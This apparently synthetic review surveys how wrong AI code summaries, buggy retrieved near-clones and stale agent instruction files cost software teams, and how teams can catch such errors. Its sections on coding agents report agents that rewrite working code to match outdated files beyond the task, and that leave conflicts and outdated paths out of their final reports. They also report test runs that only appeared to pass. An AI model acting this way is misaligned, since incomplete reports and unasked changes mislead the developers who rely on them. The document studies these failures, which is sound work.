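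The effect of a wrong comment on code generation depends on the kind of error. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) took comments that stronger models had written in their solutions to programming problems and gave them to weaker models as a starting point. Comments from solutions that passed the tests raised the weaker models' success rate by 17.2% on average. Comments from failed solutions gave no reliable gain, and comments from a different problem lowered the rate by 20.8%. Current summarisers typically produce comments that are on the right subject but contain a mistake. Such a comment seems to lose the benefit of a correct one without doing much further harm, although the average could include cases in which the model copied the mistake.

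None of these experiments used search results. The evidence about retrieved code is indirect, apart from a code-generation experiment by Geng and colleagues in *CoQuIR*. A buggy near-clone may well do more harm than a wrong comment, because a model can copy the code directly into its answer.

### Coding agents with outdated instructions

Many projects contain an instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, that coding agents read at the start of every session. These files go out of date like any other description of code. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the file required one convention and all the existing code followed another. For example, the file might require `print` for status messages in a project that uses a logging library. They then had Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI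 add a feature to each project.

The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices, even when they noticed the conflict. Claude Code pointed it out in 79 of its 80 final reports but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI mentioned it in only two of its 80 reports, and in 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the agents receive the two sources. The file arrives as an instruction and the code as tool output, which models learn to give lower priority to protect against malicious text. When the researchers added an instruction to follow the existing code in such conflicts, 91.4% of the choices matched the code. An ordinary wrong comment arrives with the code as tool output, so agents may follow it less readily than the file.

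*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three outdated lines from real projects' instruction files, using 732 runs with two Claude models. Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whether the line was outdated, corrected or missing. One line named a file the agents didn't need, and no agent went looking for it. Another gave a test command for a folder that no longer existed, and agents tried the old folder in 78 of 80 runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made about 7.8 tool calls per run with the outdated command and 5.8 with the corrected one.

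Agents followed an outdated path in 133 runs and found the right place in 130 of them, typically within a few steps. But only 21 final reports mentioned the outdated path, and no agent corrected the file, so the next session would start with the same mistake.

### When do tests catch the error?

Tests can catch a wrong description only after somebody has turned it into code, so a false explanation can go uncorrected unless a person checks it. *Between the Commits* (2026) studied one project written entirely by AI. In that project, 14.3% of the checked steps introduced a coding error, and the project's tests caught these errors before the code was saved. But roughly one in four or five of the model's responses to the developer contained an inaccuracy.

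Even when the error reaches the code, tests catch it only if they cover the behaviour it changes. In Xu and Wu's experiment, the agents made the wrong choice nine times out of ten, but tests failed in only 17 of the 160 runs. In all 17, Codex CLI had rewritten existing code, in one case removing a definition that the original tests needed. New code that only followed the wrong convention still worked, so it passed the tests.

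A near-clone returned by a search is similarly easy to miss. Most of the planted bugs in ExecRetrieval return a wrong value instead of crashing, so running the code isn't enough to catch them. Somebody has to compare the result with the right answer on an input where the two differ. For example, the edited `get_min` returns a heap's last element, so it passes any test on a heap with one element.

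Whether a test exposes a bug also depends on where its expected result comes from. GPT-4's summary of the edited `get_min`, "returns the smallest element in the heap", is false, but it describes what the code should do. A test based on that summary can therefore expose the bug, while a test based on an accurate summary of the buggy code would expect the last element and pass.

Tests can also appear to pass without running. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' runs with the outdated test command, the test program found no tests and reported an error. But the agents sent its output through a second command that shortens long text, and the system recorded only that the second command succeeded. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, the first check after the fix ran no tests, compared with none of the 40 runs with the corrected command.

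## What have software teams reported about the costs?

Maintainers and software teams describe five consequences: misdirected debugging, maintenance of surplus documentation, rework, time spent checking, and lost trust. None of them gives a figure for the hours or money lost to a wrong summary or search result.

The most direct accounts come from open-source maintainers who found errors in DeepWiki's pages about their own code. There are a handful of these accounts, and annoyed people are more likely to post than satisfied ones. The large developer surveys have thousands of respondents, but they ask about AI tools in general, which developers use mostly to write and debug code.

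No team or maintainer among them complains about code search, possibly because the harm is hard to trace. A programmer who copies a near-clone from a search result gets an ordinary-looking bug, and nothing in the code shows where it came from. A false wiki page, by contrast, stays online under the project's name, where the maintainer can find it.

### Misdirected debugging

The clearest report of actual harm comes from OpenWrt. In *Important Consideration*, a maintainer of many OpenWrt packages describes several users who reported "bugs" after reading DeepWiki. Some became quite frustrated when a package didn't behave as the generated page described. Such a report takes up the time of at least the user, who tries to make the software do something it was never meant to do, and the maintainer, who has to work out that the description is wrong and not the code. The maintainer doesn't estimate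 how much time this took.

The same maintainer still recommends DeepWiki as a starting point for exploring a project. Volunteers write OpenWrt's official documentation, which is often minimal, outdated or missing, so without a generated page, many readers would have no page to read.

The maintainer of Codebook, a spell checker for code, explains in *DeepWiki and the loss of control* that DeepWiki recommended an extension for the editor VS Code as the main way to install the program, but nobody could install that extension. The maintainer had started writing one, and the unfinished code was in the project's repository, but it didn't work and the official documentation didn't mention it. When the maintainer complained online, somebody who appeared to work on DeepWiki replied that the source code did contain an extension.

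That reply was correct, and it shows a limit of checking documentation against code. The statement that Codebook has a VS Code extension misleads users because the maintainer never released it. The source code may not show that, so the statement could easily pass a check like the one Bae, Lee and colleagues ran on DeepWiki's pages.

The maintainer doesn't mention any user who went looking for the extension, so the wasted time is a reasonable prediction rather than an observation. The maintainer openly dislikes the company behind DeepWiki, but the example is specific enough for others to check. The maintainer praises the site's navigation and its links from the text to the relevant source code. However, every section the maintainer examined looked fine at first but contained at least one minor factual error.

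### Documentation that somebody has to maintain

Generated documentation creates work for people who may never have asked for it. In a post on the Scala programming language's forum, *"AI" slop claiming to be "documentation"*, a member complains that most details on DeepWiki's Scala 3 page are wrong. The member expects that correcting them would take a massive effort and that the next automatic update would probably undo the corrections. This is weak evidence because the post gives no example of an error. Another member asked for one that could be checked against the source code, but got no answer in the thread.

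Maintainers also disagree about how much control they have over these pages. According to the OpenWrt maintainer, anyone can edit a page, but DeepWiki doesn't regenerate it when the code changes and nobody can have it removed. According to the Scala post, removal is possible after enough pressure on the company. Codebook's maintainer says that getting a page updated requires an email address. The service may have changed between these posts.

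Some developers worry that generated wikis could gradually weaken official documentation. In *What do you think about DeepWiki for ParaView?*, a thread on the forum of a program for visualising scientific data, one participant points out that people who read the official documentation also notice and fix gaps and inconsistencies. If they read a generated wiki instead, the project loses those corrections, and its developers have less reason to write documentation. The generated pages could then get worse too, since DeepWiki draws partly on what the developers wrote. The participant is making a prediction and does not report that contributions have fallen.

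Teams can also create surplus documentation themselves. *AI-generated documentation* (Distel, 2026) describes a team of three developers at the software company Hotovo who work across several repositories, each with a different AI workflow. Their coding agents produced comments, specifications, implementation plans and architecture descriptions along with the code. One new feature could add text in several places, sometimes repeating the same information, and later code changes left some of that text out of date.

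Duplicated information is hard to maintain because one missed copy can mislead somebody. Suppose a time limit appears in a comment, a specification, a plan and an architecture page. If each copy has an independent 90% chance of being updated when the limit changes, the chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

Deleting the extra files can also remove useful information. Distel notes that specifications give agents useful context, particularly for complex features, and may be the only record of why the team made a decision. A file that records a business rule can stay useful for years, but a list of the steps an agent took may be obsolete as soon as the agent finishes.

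Distel's article is a company blog post about one small team. It doesn't report costs in hours, and it describes the worst outcome, in which an agent treats an outdated specification as authoritative, only as a possibility. Xu and Wu's experiment with outdated instruction files makes that outcome plausible.

Other teams have the opposite problem. For *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026 and interviewed 20 of them in September. The researchers, most of whom work at Penta Global Limited in Dhaka, asked about ten kinds of technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes take more work. Of the 20 interviewees, 16 had found it hard to recover the reasoning behind AI-generated code, and seven of those blamed missing comments or documentation.

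In the survey, 39% of developers agreed that AI-assisted development may lead to incomplete or low-quality documentation, and 31% disagreed. This was the lowest agreement for any of the ten kinds of debt, while 69% saw a risk to a system's long-term architecture. Documentation is therefore a fairly minor worry for these developers. But the question was about what may happen, and developers can't worry about documentation errors they haven't noticed.

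Reviewers object to surplus text when they see it. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) sorts 4,729 review comments on agent instruction files into 16 kinds of concern. Five of these, including triviality, overreach and hallucinated content, don't appear in earlier classifications of reviews of code, documentation or prompts. Comments about whether a passage belongs in the file come almost entirely from people, while AI reviewers comment more on structure and formatting. A team that leaves review to another model may therefore keep text that a person would have cut.

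### Rework

The review of Huawei's HarmonyOS documentation by Li, Chen and colleagues comes closest to a company evaluation of a summarisation tool. Experts rejected about 80 of the 580 summaries by the team's own system, but only 38 misdescribed a function or left out something critical. At least half of the rejections must therefore have had other causes, such as style or terminology. A team that attributes every rewritten summary to a factual error would overestimate the cost of such errors.

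Automated code review provides some evidence about rework caused by wrong explanations. The model reads a proposed change and comments on it, which is close to summarisation, although the comments also recommend edits. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of developers reported incorrect feedback because the model lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, and 28% because it lacked code or documentation outside the change under review. One interviewee described AI comments that make sense on the surface, so people change the code to match and introduce problems. The team then has to undo those changes.

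Rework is also the most common complaint about AI-generated code in the Bangladeshi survey. When Jahan and colleagues asked for an example of AI causing technical debt or other problems, 33 of the 109 people who gave a usable answer (30%) described having to rewrite, correct or revert code. Another 23 (21%) described code that ignored the project's requirements or context, often because a model misread the codebase. In one case, an AI-assisted restructuring broke an existing business requirement. One interviewee's assistant changed behaviour that was unusual but intentional, a mistake a model could make if it inferred the code's purpose from common practice.

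These percentages can't show how often rework happens, because the question was specifically about a bad experience. A matching question about a good experience was answered by 118 people. The most common benefit was help with restructuring code, mentioned by 46 people (39%), followed by help with understanding code (25 people, 21%) and documentation (17 people, 14%). So more people mentioned code comprehension as a benefit than mentioned incorrect or invented output as a problem (20 people), although that second category includes wrong code as well as wrong information.

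In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Bavota (2026) looked for rework, starting with 914 GitHub commits whose messages appeared to attribute a fix to a problem in AI-generated code and removing false matches by hand. The study added 299 conversations with AI tools in which the text suggested that the model had made a mistake, and interviews with 20 practitioners and researchers. The resulting taxonomy has 87 types of quality issue, many more than a list of functional bugs would contain.

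This method finds errors that somebody noticed, fixed and blamed on AI, so it is a good source of examples but a poor way to measure plausible errors, which people tend to miss. If a programmer trusts a false description and writes the faulty code by hand, the later fix probably won't mention AI. The taxonomy also concerns generated code, so it is only indirect evidence about tools that search or explain existing code.

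Reports from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, suggest that some of the rework comes after release. For the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and collected more than 100 hours of qualitative data. They conclude that AI amplifies what an organisation already does well or badly. Harvey (2025) reports in *DORA 2025*, a summary of the year's research, that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability, meaning that teams deliver more changes and more of them cause problems. Wrong descriptions of code may contribute, but a survey about AI in general can't separate their effect from that of bugs in generated code, larger changes or hurried reviews.

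### Checking time

Checking every generated summary properly would take a long time. The Java experts who worked with Maharaj and colleagues needed at least 30 minutes per summary, and 31.6% of the summaries were faulty. At that rate, a team would spend at least about 95 minutes for each faulty summary it found. This estimate is probably too high for everyday use, because the experts' check was unusually thorough and the models were older. But even at three minutes per summary, a project with 3,000 documented functions would need about 150 hours to check them all once.

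In the survey by Jahan and colleagues, 89.8% of developers said they regularly verify AI-generated code before using it, and 78.1% said they use manual review, which was more common than automated testing. The survey did not measure how long checking takes or how many errors it finds. Only 11 of the 109 people who described a problem (10%) mentioned extra review effort.

For some, though, reviewing takes extreme effort. One interviewee had generated about 65,000 lines of code in five days and still hadn't opened all the files after two weeks of reviewing. Generated documentation can pile up in the same way. A survey respondent had pushed generated code without review because of a deadline.

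Surveys paid for by software vendors suggest that time spent correcting AI output offsets some of the gains. Atlassian, which sells tools for managing software projects, surveys developers every year about their experience. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share of developers who save ten or more hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Engineering leaders report spending more time than developers do managing and correcting AI output. Only 28% of developers notice clearly less friction in their work than before AI.

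A drop from 68% to 26% is so large that I would be wrong to attribute it all to correction work.

 The two years' respondents may differ, and developers may now take for granted savings that they would have counted a year ago.

Undo, which sells AI-powered tools for finding the root causes of bugs, paid the research firm Coleman Parkes for another survey. According to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), the survey's main conclusion is that coding agents have sped up code generation but moved the bottleneck to debugging, understanding code and maintenance. This agrees with the accounts from Bangladesh, but it would also help Undo sell its product, so it adds little independent evidence.

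Some of the lost time may be temporary. The DevOps Paradox podcast episode *DOP 365* (2026) summarises a May 2026 DORA report on the financial return from AI. The report describes a dip in productivity over the first one to three months, followed by a rise. Time spent learning a tool should shrink with practice, but time spent checking its descriptions will shrink only if they become more accurate or developers check fewer of them.

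### Lost trust

Most developers trust AI output only under certain conditions. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* received 30,903 responses from 169 countries, and 14,304 people answered the question about trust:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
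| Don't trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's 2026 survey results don't show whether developers' trust in AI has recovered, because the answer options changed. In 2025 the survey asked whether developers trusted the accuracy of AI output. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that 33% did, down from 43% in 2024. For 2026, Stack Overflow counts every answer that involves some trust, which gives 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. The two figures aren't comparable, since someone who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks counts towards the 87% but could easily have answered "no" to the earlier question.

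Our World in Data cautions that frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey, so the results may not represent developers worldwide. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells its archive of answers to companies that want to improve their AI systems.

The most common answer, that developers trust output that is easy to verify, applies better to code than to explanations, because tests can't check explanations directly. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), a training company's article on the same survey, reports that 49.7% of developers use AI to understand a new codebase. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers often missed errors even with the code in front of them, so these developers may be wrong if they believe they can check an explanation by glancing at the code.

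Most developers still view AI positively. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 62% of respondents view AI favourably, as do 71% of those who use it daily. Of those who use coding assistants or agents, 73% do so every day. Distrust seems to affect what developers use AI for more than whether they use it. However, in *Level Up!*, 11% of developers reported reducing AI code review after negative feedback from colleagues.

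Developers also want AI tools to cite their sources. In the Stack Overflow survey, 93% consider this at least somewhat important, and 16% visit Stack Overflow more often to check the source of an AI answer. A citation makes checking faster, but it can also make a misleading statement more convincing. DeepWiki links many of its sections to the source code. A Codebook user who followed such a link for the VS Code extension could have found real code for a product that nobody could install.

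## What can a team do to catch or reduce these errors?

For search, the most reliable remedy is to run tests on the first few results and keep only the code that passes. Retraining a search model or a reranker to prefer working code also helps, but it leaves many errors. Automatic checks on summaries are weaker, because they catch invented files and names more easily than false descriptions of real code. A team that depends on summaries therefore has to check a sample by hand to find out how often its summaries are wrong.

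### Testing the results or filtering the index

In ExecRetrieval, Gemini Embedding 2 ranks correct code first for 33.1% of queries, but includes it in the first five results for 99.7%. A tool that ran each query's tests on those five functions and returned the first to pass would be right equally often. This is an upper limit, because the same tests define which code counts as correct, and few teams have tests that thorough. Tests also can't recover a function that the search missed. BM25, a keyword formula, has correct code in its first ten results for only 42.2% of queries, so testing all ten could not do better than that.

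A team can test retrieved code by running it, an idea that comes from code generation. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) describes a tool that runs every candidate program on a set of tests and ranks the candidates by how many they pass. Retrieved code is harder to test this way because a function from an existing project may need that project's types, data and settings to run. Somebody also has to decide what the right output is, as Geng and colleagues point out. Flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, also waste time.

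Running unknown code is also a security risk. ExecRetrieval's test runner stops each set of tests after five seconds but doesn't restrict access to files or the network, so Kapoor and Khan advise against using it on untrusted code.

A less resource-intensive option is to keep broken code out of the index. A system that stores an agent's failed attempts often has the test results too, so it can leave those attempts out. A team can also index only the current version of a project. In ExecRetrieval, the best system almost always ranked correct code first once the near-clones were removed, but filtering can't remove bugs that nobody has found.

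### Retraining the search model

Geng and colleagues retrained 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions of RepLLaMA, an open search model. The training data contrasted correct contest programs with failed ones and fast programs with slow ones, using problems that don't appear in the CoQuIR benchmark. For security, they had language models write code with and without known vulnerabilities and kept the examples on which two models agreed. They also included ordinary text-search data.

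Pairwise preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model ranks the good code above the flawed code, rose by 20–30%. The relevance scores, nDCG and MRR, hardly changed, so the models did not become worse at finding code on the right subject.

Many errors would remain even after a gain of 20–30%. On buggy contest programs, the 8-billion-parameter model initially ranked the correct program above the failed one in 48.6% of pairs. The gain would raise this to 58–63% if it is relative, or 69–79% if it is in percentage points, so the model would still rank 21–42% of pairs incorrectly.

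The result for outdated library functions may also be less general than it looks. The benchmark uses 145 pairs of old and new functions, and the training data comes from the same collection. The model may have learned only which names are out of date, which wouldn't help when a library retires another function.

The researchers then tested whether better search results lead to better generated code. They gave the top five results to three small code generators, CodeGen, InCoder and SantaCoder. The search pool held secure and vulnerable code for nine kinds of security flaw. With the retrained search model, all three generators wrote vulnerable code less often, according to CodeQL, a tool that scans code for known vulnerability patterns. In a similar test, with the retrained model and examples of good code, the generators used current library functions more often and deprecated ones less often.

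These generators have 1 to 6 billion parameters and are several years old, so the effect on current models could be quite different. The experiment also covers only security and outdated functions, so it doesn't show whether retraining would prevent off-by-one errors in generated code.

### Choosing a reranker

A reranker reads the query and the code together, so it ought to be better than an embedding model at spotting a bug. Xue and colleagues tested four ready-made rerankers on CoREB, their benchmark of contest programs. Each one reordered the 128 best results from the embedding model C2LLM-7B. The table gives the change in nDCG@10:

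| Task | Worst reranker | Best reranker (Qwen3-Reranker-4B) |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-code | −8.3% | −0.1% |
| Code-to-text | −22.4% | −3.2% |
| Code-to-code | about −9% | +3.3% |

Reranking made the results worse in 11 of the 12 combinations of reranker and task. The one gain was small and came from only 166 queries, so it could be due to chance.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-Reranker-4B further on 3.1 million examples, including correct and failed programs from the older CoREB release. Of the five rerankers, only this one improved the ranking on all three tasks. They tested it on the newer release, which has different problems, but the same two language models wrote the programs in both releases, so the reranker may have learned mistakes typical of those models.

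It is also unclear how much the failed programs contributed. The older release has about 11,800 labelled pairs, a tiny part of the training data, and the rest came from ordinary code datasets. A higher nDCG doesn't necessarily mean that the reranker ranked fewer failed programs first, because the score also rises when it gets better at finding programs for the right problem. Kapoor and Khan leave rerankers to future work, so the effect of rerankers on ExecRetrieval's near-clones is unknown. A team should test a reranker on its own code before adding it.

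### Searching by text and opening files

Many coding agents search by text instead of embeddings. They read the matching code before using it, so they can notice a reversed comparison sign. But a text search returns a near-clone as readily as the original. According to *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026), text search also doesn't show which functions call each other, which classes inherit from which, or where a configuration value ends up, so the agent has to work these out through further searches.

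Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings vs. Grep*, compared the two kinds of search on 1,265 descriptions of code changes from ten Python projects. The descriptions were either issue reports from a standard benchmark or the original text of pull requests. The system had to find the files that each change edited. For one version of the text search, a language model read the description and added likely names of functions, files and errors to the query. These are the nDCG@10 scores:

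| Descriptions | Embeddings | BM25 | BM25 with added names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue reports | 0.532 | 0.498 | 0.613 |
| Pull requests, 2026 | 0.597 | 0.539 | 0.651 |
| Pull requests, 2023 | 0.544 | 0.455 | 0.603 |
| Pull requests, 2022 | 0.572 | 0.447 | 0.635 |

With the added names, BM25 scores higher than embeddings in every row, though only its lead on issue reports is too large to be due to chance. BM25 does much better here than in *CLARC* or ExecRetrieval, probably in part because descriptions of real changes often name the code concerned, while the queries in *CLARC* omit names by design. It also helped that the researchers let BM25 score whole files. When they split the files into 1,000-character chunks, as embedding models need, the embeddings' lead on issue reports grew from 0.034 to 0.121.

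BM25 and the embedding model often fail on different queries. For example, one change in the data library pandas concerns the function `reset_index`. When the query was a rewritten description of the problem, BM25 ranked the right file first and the embedding model ranked it seventh. When the query was the original title, which contains the words "DOC" and "docs", the embedding model ranked the right file first, while BM25 ranked it eighth and put a documentation file on top.

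A team can avoid having to choose by combining the rankings. Reciprocal rank fusion gives each file d the score

$$\mathrm{RRF}(d)=\sum_{i}\frac{1}{k+\mathrm{rank}_i(d)}$$

where rankᵢ is the file's position in ranking i and k is a constant, often 60. A file ranked first and seventh gets 1/61 + 1/67 = 0.031, and one ranked second and thirtieth gets 0.027. In a test on 539 new queries, this fusion scored 0.551, against 0.533 for embeddings and 0.432 for BM25. Choosing the better method for each query would have done better still, but none of the roughly 30 automatic selectors that Xue, Zhang and colleagues built could do this reliably.

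For agents, the search tool seems to matter less than the language model. On 96 tasks, the rate at which an agent edited exactly the right files differed by only about 4 percentage points between ordinary text search, a BM25 index and an embedding index. On 30 of those tasks, the rate ranged from 3% to 30% depending on the language model and its setup. The researchers didn't run tests on the edits, so the experiment measured whether agents found the right files, not whether they fixed the problem. With so few tasks, it could also have missed a modest difference between search tools.

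Other evidence is less direct. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and Lumer, 2026) found that text search generally beat embedding search in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, but its 116 questions were about past conversations, not code. *CodeGrep* (2026) describes a separate model trained to search text, match file paths and read files for up to three rounds. The model then passes a short list of files to a coding agent.

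### Confidence scores and citations for summaries

A language model assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word it writes, and a tool can combine these into a confidence score for the whole summary. In *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Generated Code Summaries with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed (2024) used the geometric mean of the probabilities and tested GPT-3.5, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder on 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python functions.

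The raw confidence scores were far too high. GPT-3.5's confidence on Python differed from its actual success rate by 68 percentage points on average. Fitting a simple curve that converts raw confidence into an observed success rate reduced the average gap to between 1 and 3 points for every model.

A small gap doesn't make the scores very informative, however. CodeLlama succeeded on 26% of the Java functions, so a tool that reported 26% confidence for every summary would have almost no gap but could not identify the bad ones. A better measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Always reporting 26% gives 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.19, and the adjusted scores give 0.17, an improvement of about a tenth. Virk and colleagues consider this good by the standards of weather forecasting, but a developer relying on the scores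 would still accept many bad summaries and reject many good ones.

The larger problem is that a summary counts as a "success" here if it closely resembles the human-written one, as measured by BERTScore. In the paper's example of a failure, the summary contains nothing false but leaves out something the developer mentioned. A false summary can also count as a success if it matches an outdated comment. These scores may help a team find summaries that are unlike its usual documentation, but they are not evidence that a summary is true.

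Citations make a summary easier to check. In *Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension* (2025), the system has to cite the files and lines behind each answer, and a program checks that the citations overlap with code the system retrieved. *Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension* reports no hallucinations with this method. ChatGPT, answering from memory, had a hallucination rate of 45% on questions about specific frameworks. It cited files that don't exist, or line numbers that were off by 50 to 200.

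The comparison is uneven because ChatGPT had no access to the current code. The zero is also less impressive because the check rejects exactly this kind of error. The check can catch an invented file or a reference to an old version, but a false description of real lines would pass. For example, a summary could cite the correct lines of `get_min` and still misstate its return value.

### A test on the team's own code

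Published scores are measured on other people's code and queries, so a team that relies on these tools should test them on its own. About 100 queries are enough to reveal large problems.

1. **Collect real queries.** Take them from search logs, issue titles or questions to colleagues, and keep the original wording. In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, rewriting descriptions of the same changes noticeably altered how the two search methods compared.
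2. **Plant tested bugs.** For each query, choose a correct function that has good tests. Copy it, make one small edit, and keep the copy only if it fails at least one test. Put the copies in a separate test index, never in the project itself.
3. **Run the searches.** Calculate exec@1 and exec@10, with and without the planted copies.
4. **Rename the identifiers.** Replace names consistently in another copy of the code, confirm that the tests still pass, and search again. A large drop means that the search depends heavily on names, so it will probably also struggle with badly named functions.
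5. **Compare summaries.** Have the model summarise the correct and the edited version of each function in separate sessions, with the same prompt. A person then checks whether the difference between the two summaries reveals the edit.

The tests in step 2 are essential because code that a model labels as buggy may be correct. When Kapoor and Khan restricted GPT-5.4 to small mechanical edits, only 3 of its 4,112 first attempts at buggy code passed their tests. Telling the model that the code must return a wrong value and not crash also reduced the share of variants they had to reject for crashing from 24% to 3%.

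Suppose exec@1 is 0.90 without the planted bugs and 0.60 with one per query, while exec@10 stays at 0.97. Choosing at random between the correct function and its broken copy would give an exec@1 of 0.45, so 0.60 is only a little better than chance. The search finds the right function but often ranks the broken copy above it, so testing the first ten results would help. If exec@10 were also low, the search would be missing the function, and the team should first try combining embeddings with text search.

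In step 5, it helps to count false summaries separately from those that are just too general to mention the edit. Khatib and colleagues had people make the comparison because overlap metrics are unreliable. They also considered having a model rebuild the code from the summary and testing the result, but rebuilding errors could have hidden whether the summary mentioned the edit.

Teams that use an LLM judge to check summaries can test the judge on summaries with known errors. Bae and colleagues publish a prompt for generating plausible summaries with at least one false sentence, for example about a name, a type or what the code does. The test set should also include true summaries, because a judge that rejected everything would catch every false one.

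### How many summaries should a team check?

The mutation test shows whether summaries follow changes in behaviour, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary summaries are false. For that, somebody has to check a random sample. If x of n summaries are false, the observed rate is p = x/n, and the 95% Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate:

$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

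With 5 false summaries in 100, p is 0.05 and the formula gives (0.0692 ± 0.0468)/1.0384, or about 2% to 11%. In a project with 3,000 summaries, that means anywhere from about 65 to 335 false ones. Larger samples narrow the range slowly:

| False summaries found | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 5 of 100 | 5% | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
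| 20 of 400 | 5% | 3.3% to 7.6% |

So a team that finds no errors in a sample of 100 summaries could still have more than 100 false ones among the 3,000. A sample of 100 is also too small to reliably distinguish a tool with a 5% error rate from one with a 10% error rate.

The interval accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for errors that the reviewers miss. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers recognised only 49% of wrong assertions. If reviewers were no better at spotting false summaries, the 5 they found would suggest that about 10 of the 100 were false. Reviewers should miss fewer if they work through a specific input, as the successful participants in that experiment usually did.

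### When is a cheap check enough?

Most of the cost is people's time. Creating ExecRetrieval's code, tests and bugs cost $108.53 in model fees for 926 tasks, or about 12 cents each, so 100 similar tasks would cost about $12. Checking 100 summaries by hand would take 5 hours at three minutes each, or 50 hours at half an hour each. Checking all 3,000 automatically would be much cheaper, at ReFEree's 0.4 cents each or $12 in total, but people would still have to review the summaries it flagged.

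A full test is hard to justify when a mistake would do little harm. If developers use search only to find the right file and then read the code, a wrong first result usually delays them by a few seconds. The same is true of a summary that only helps somebody decide which function to open. In these cases, trying about twenty typical queries and reading a handful of summaries next to their code should be enough to reveal a clearly unsuitable tool.

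Reading the code offers less protection when somebody is about to reuse it or rely on a detail of its behaviour, because the programmers in the assertion experiment could also see the code. Running the function on one well-chosen input is a better check and takes a minute or two.

The full test is worth running when nobody will read the code before acting on the result. This happens when search results go straight into an agent's prompt, or when a team publishes generated documentation for users who can't easily check it. The search part of the test is also worth running on an index of generated solutions or old commits, where near-clones are likely to be common. The team should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or what it indexes.
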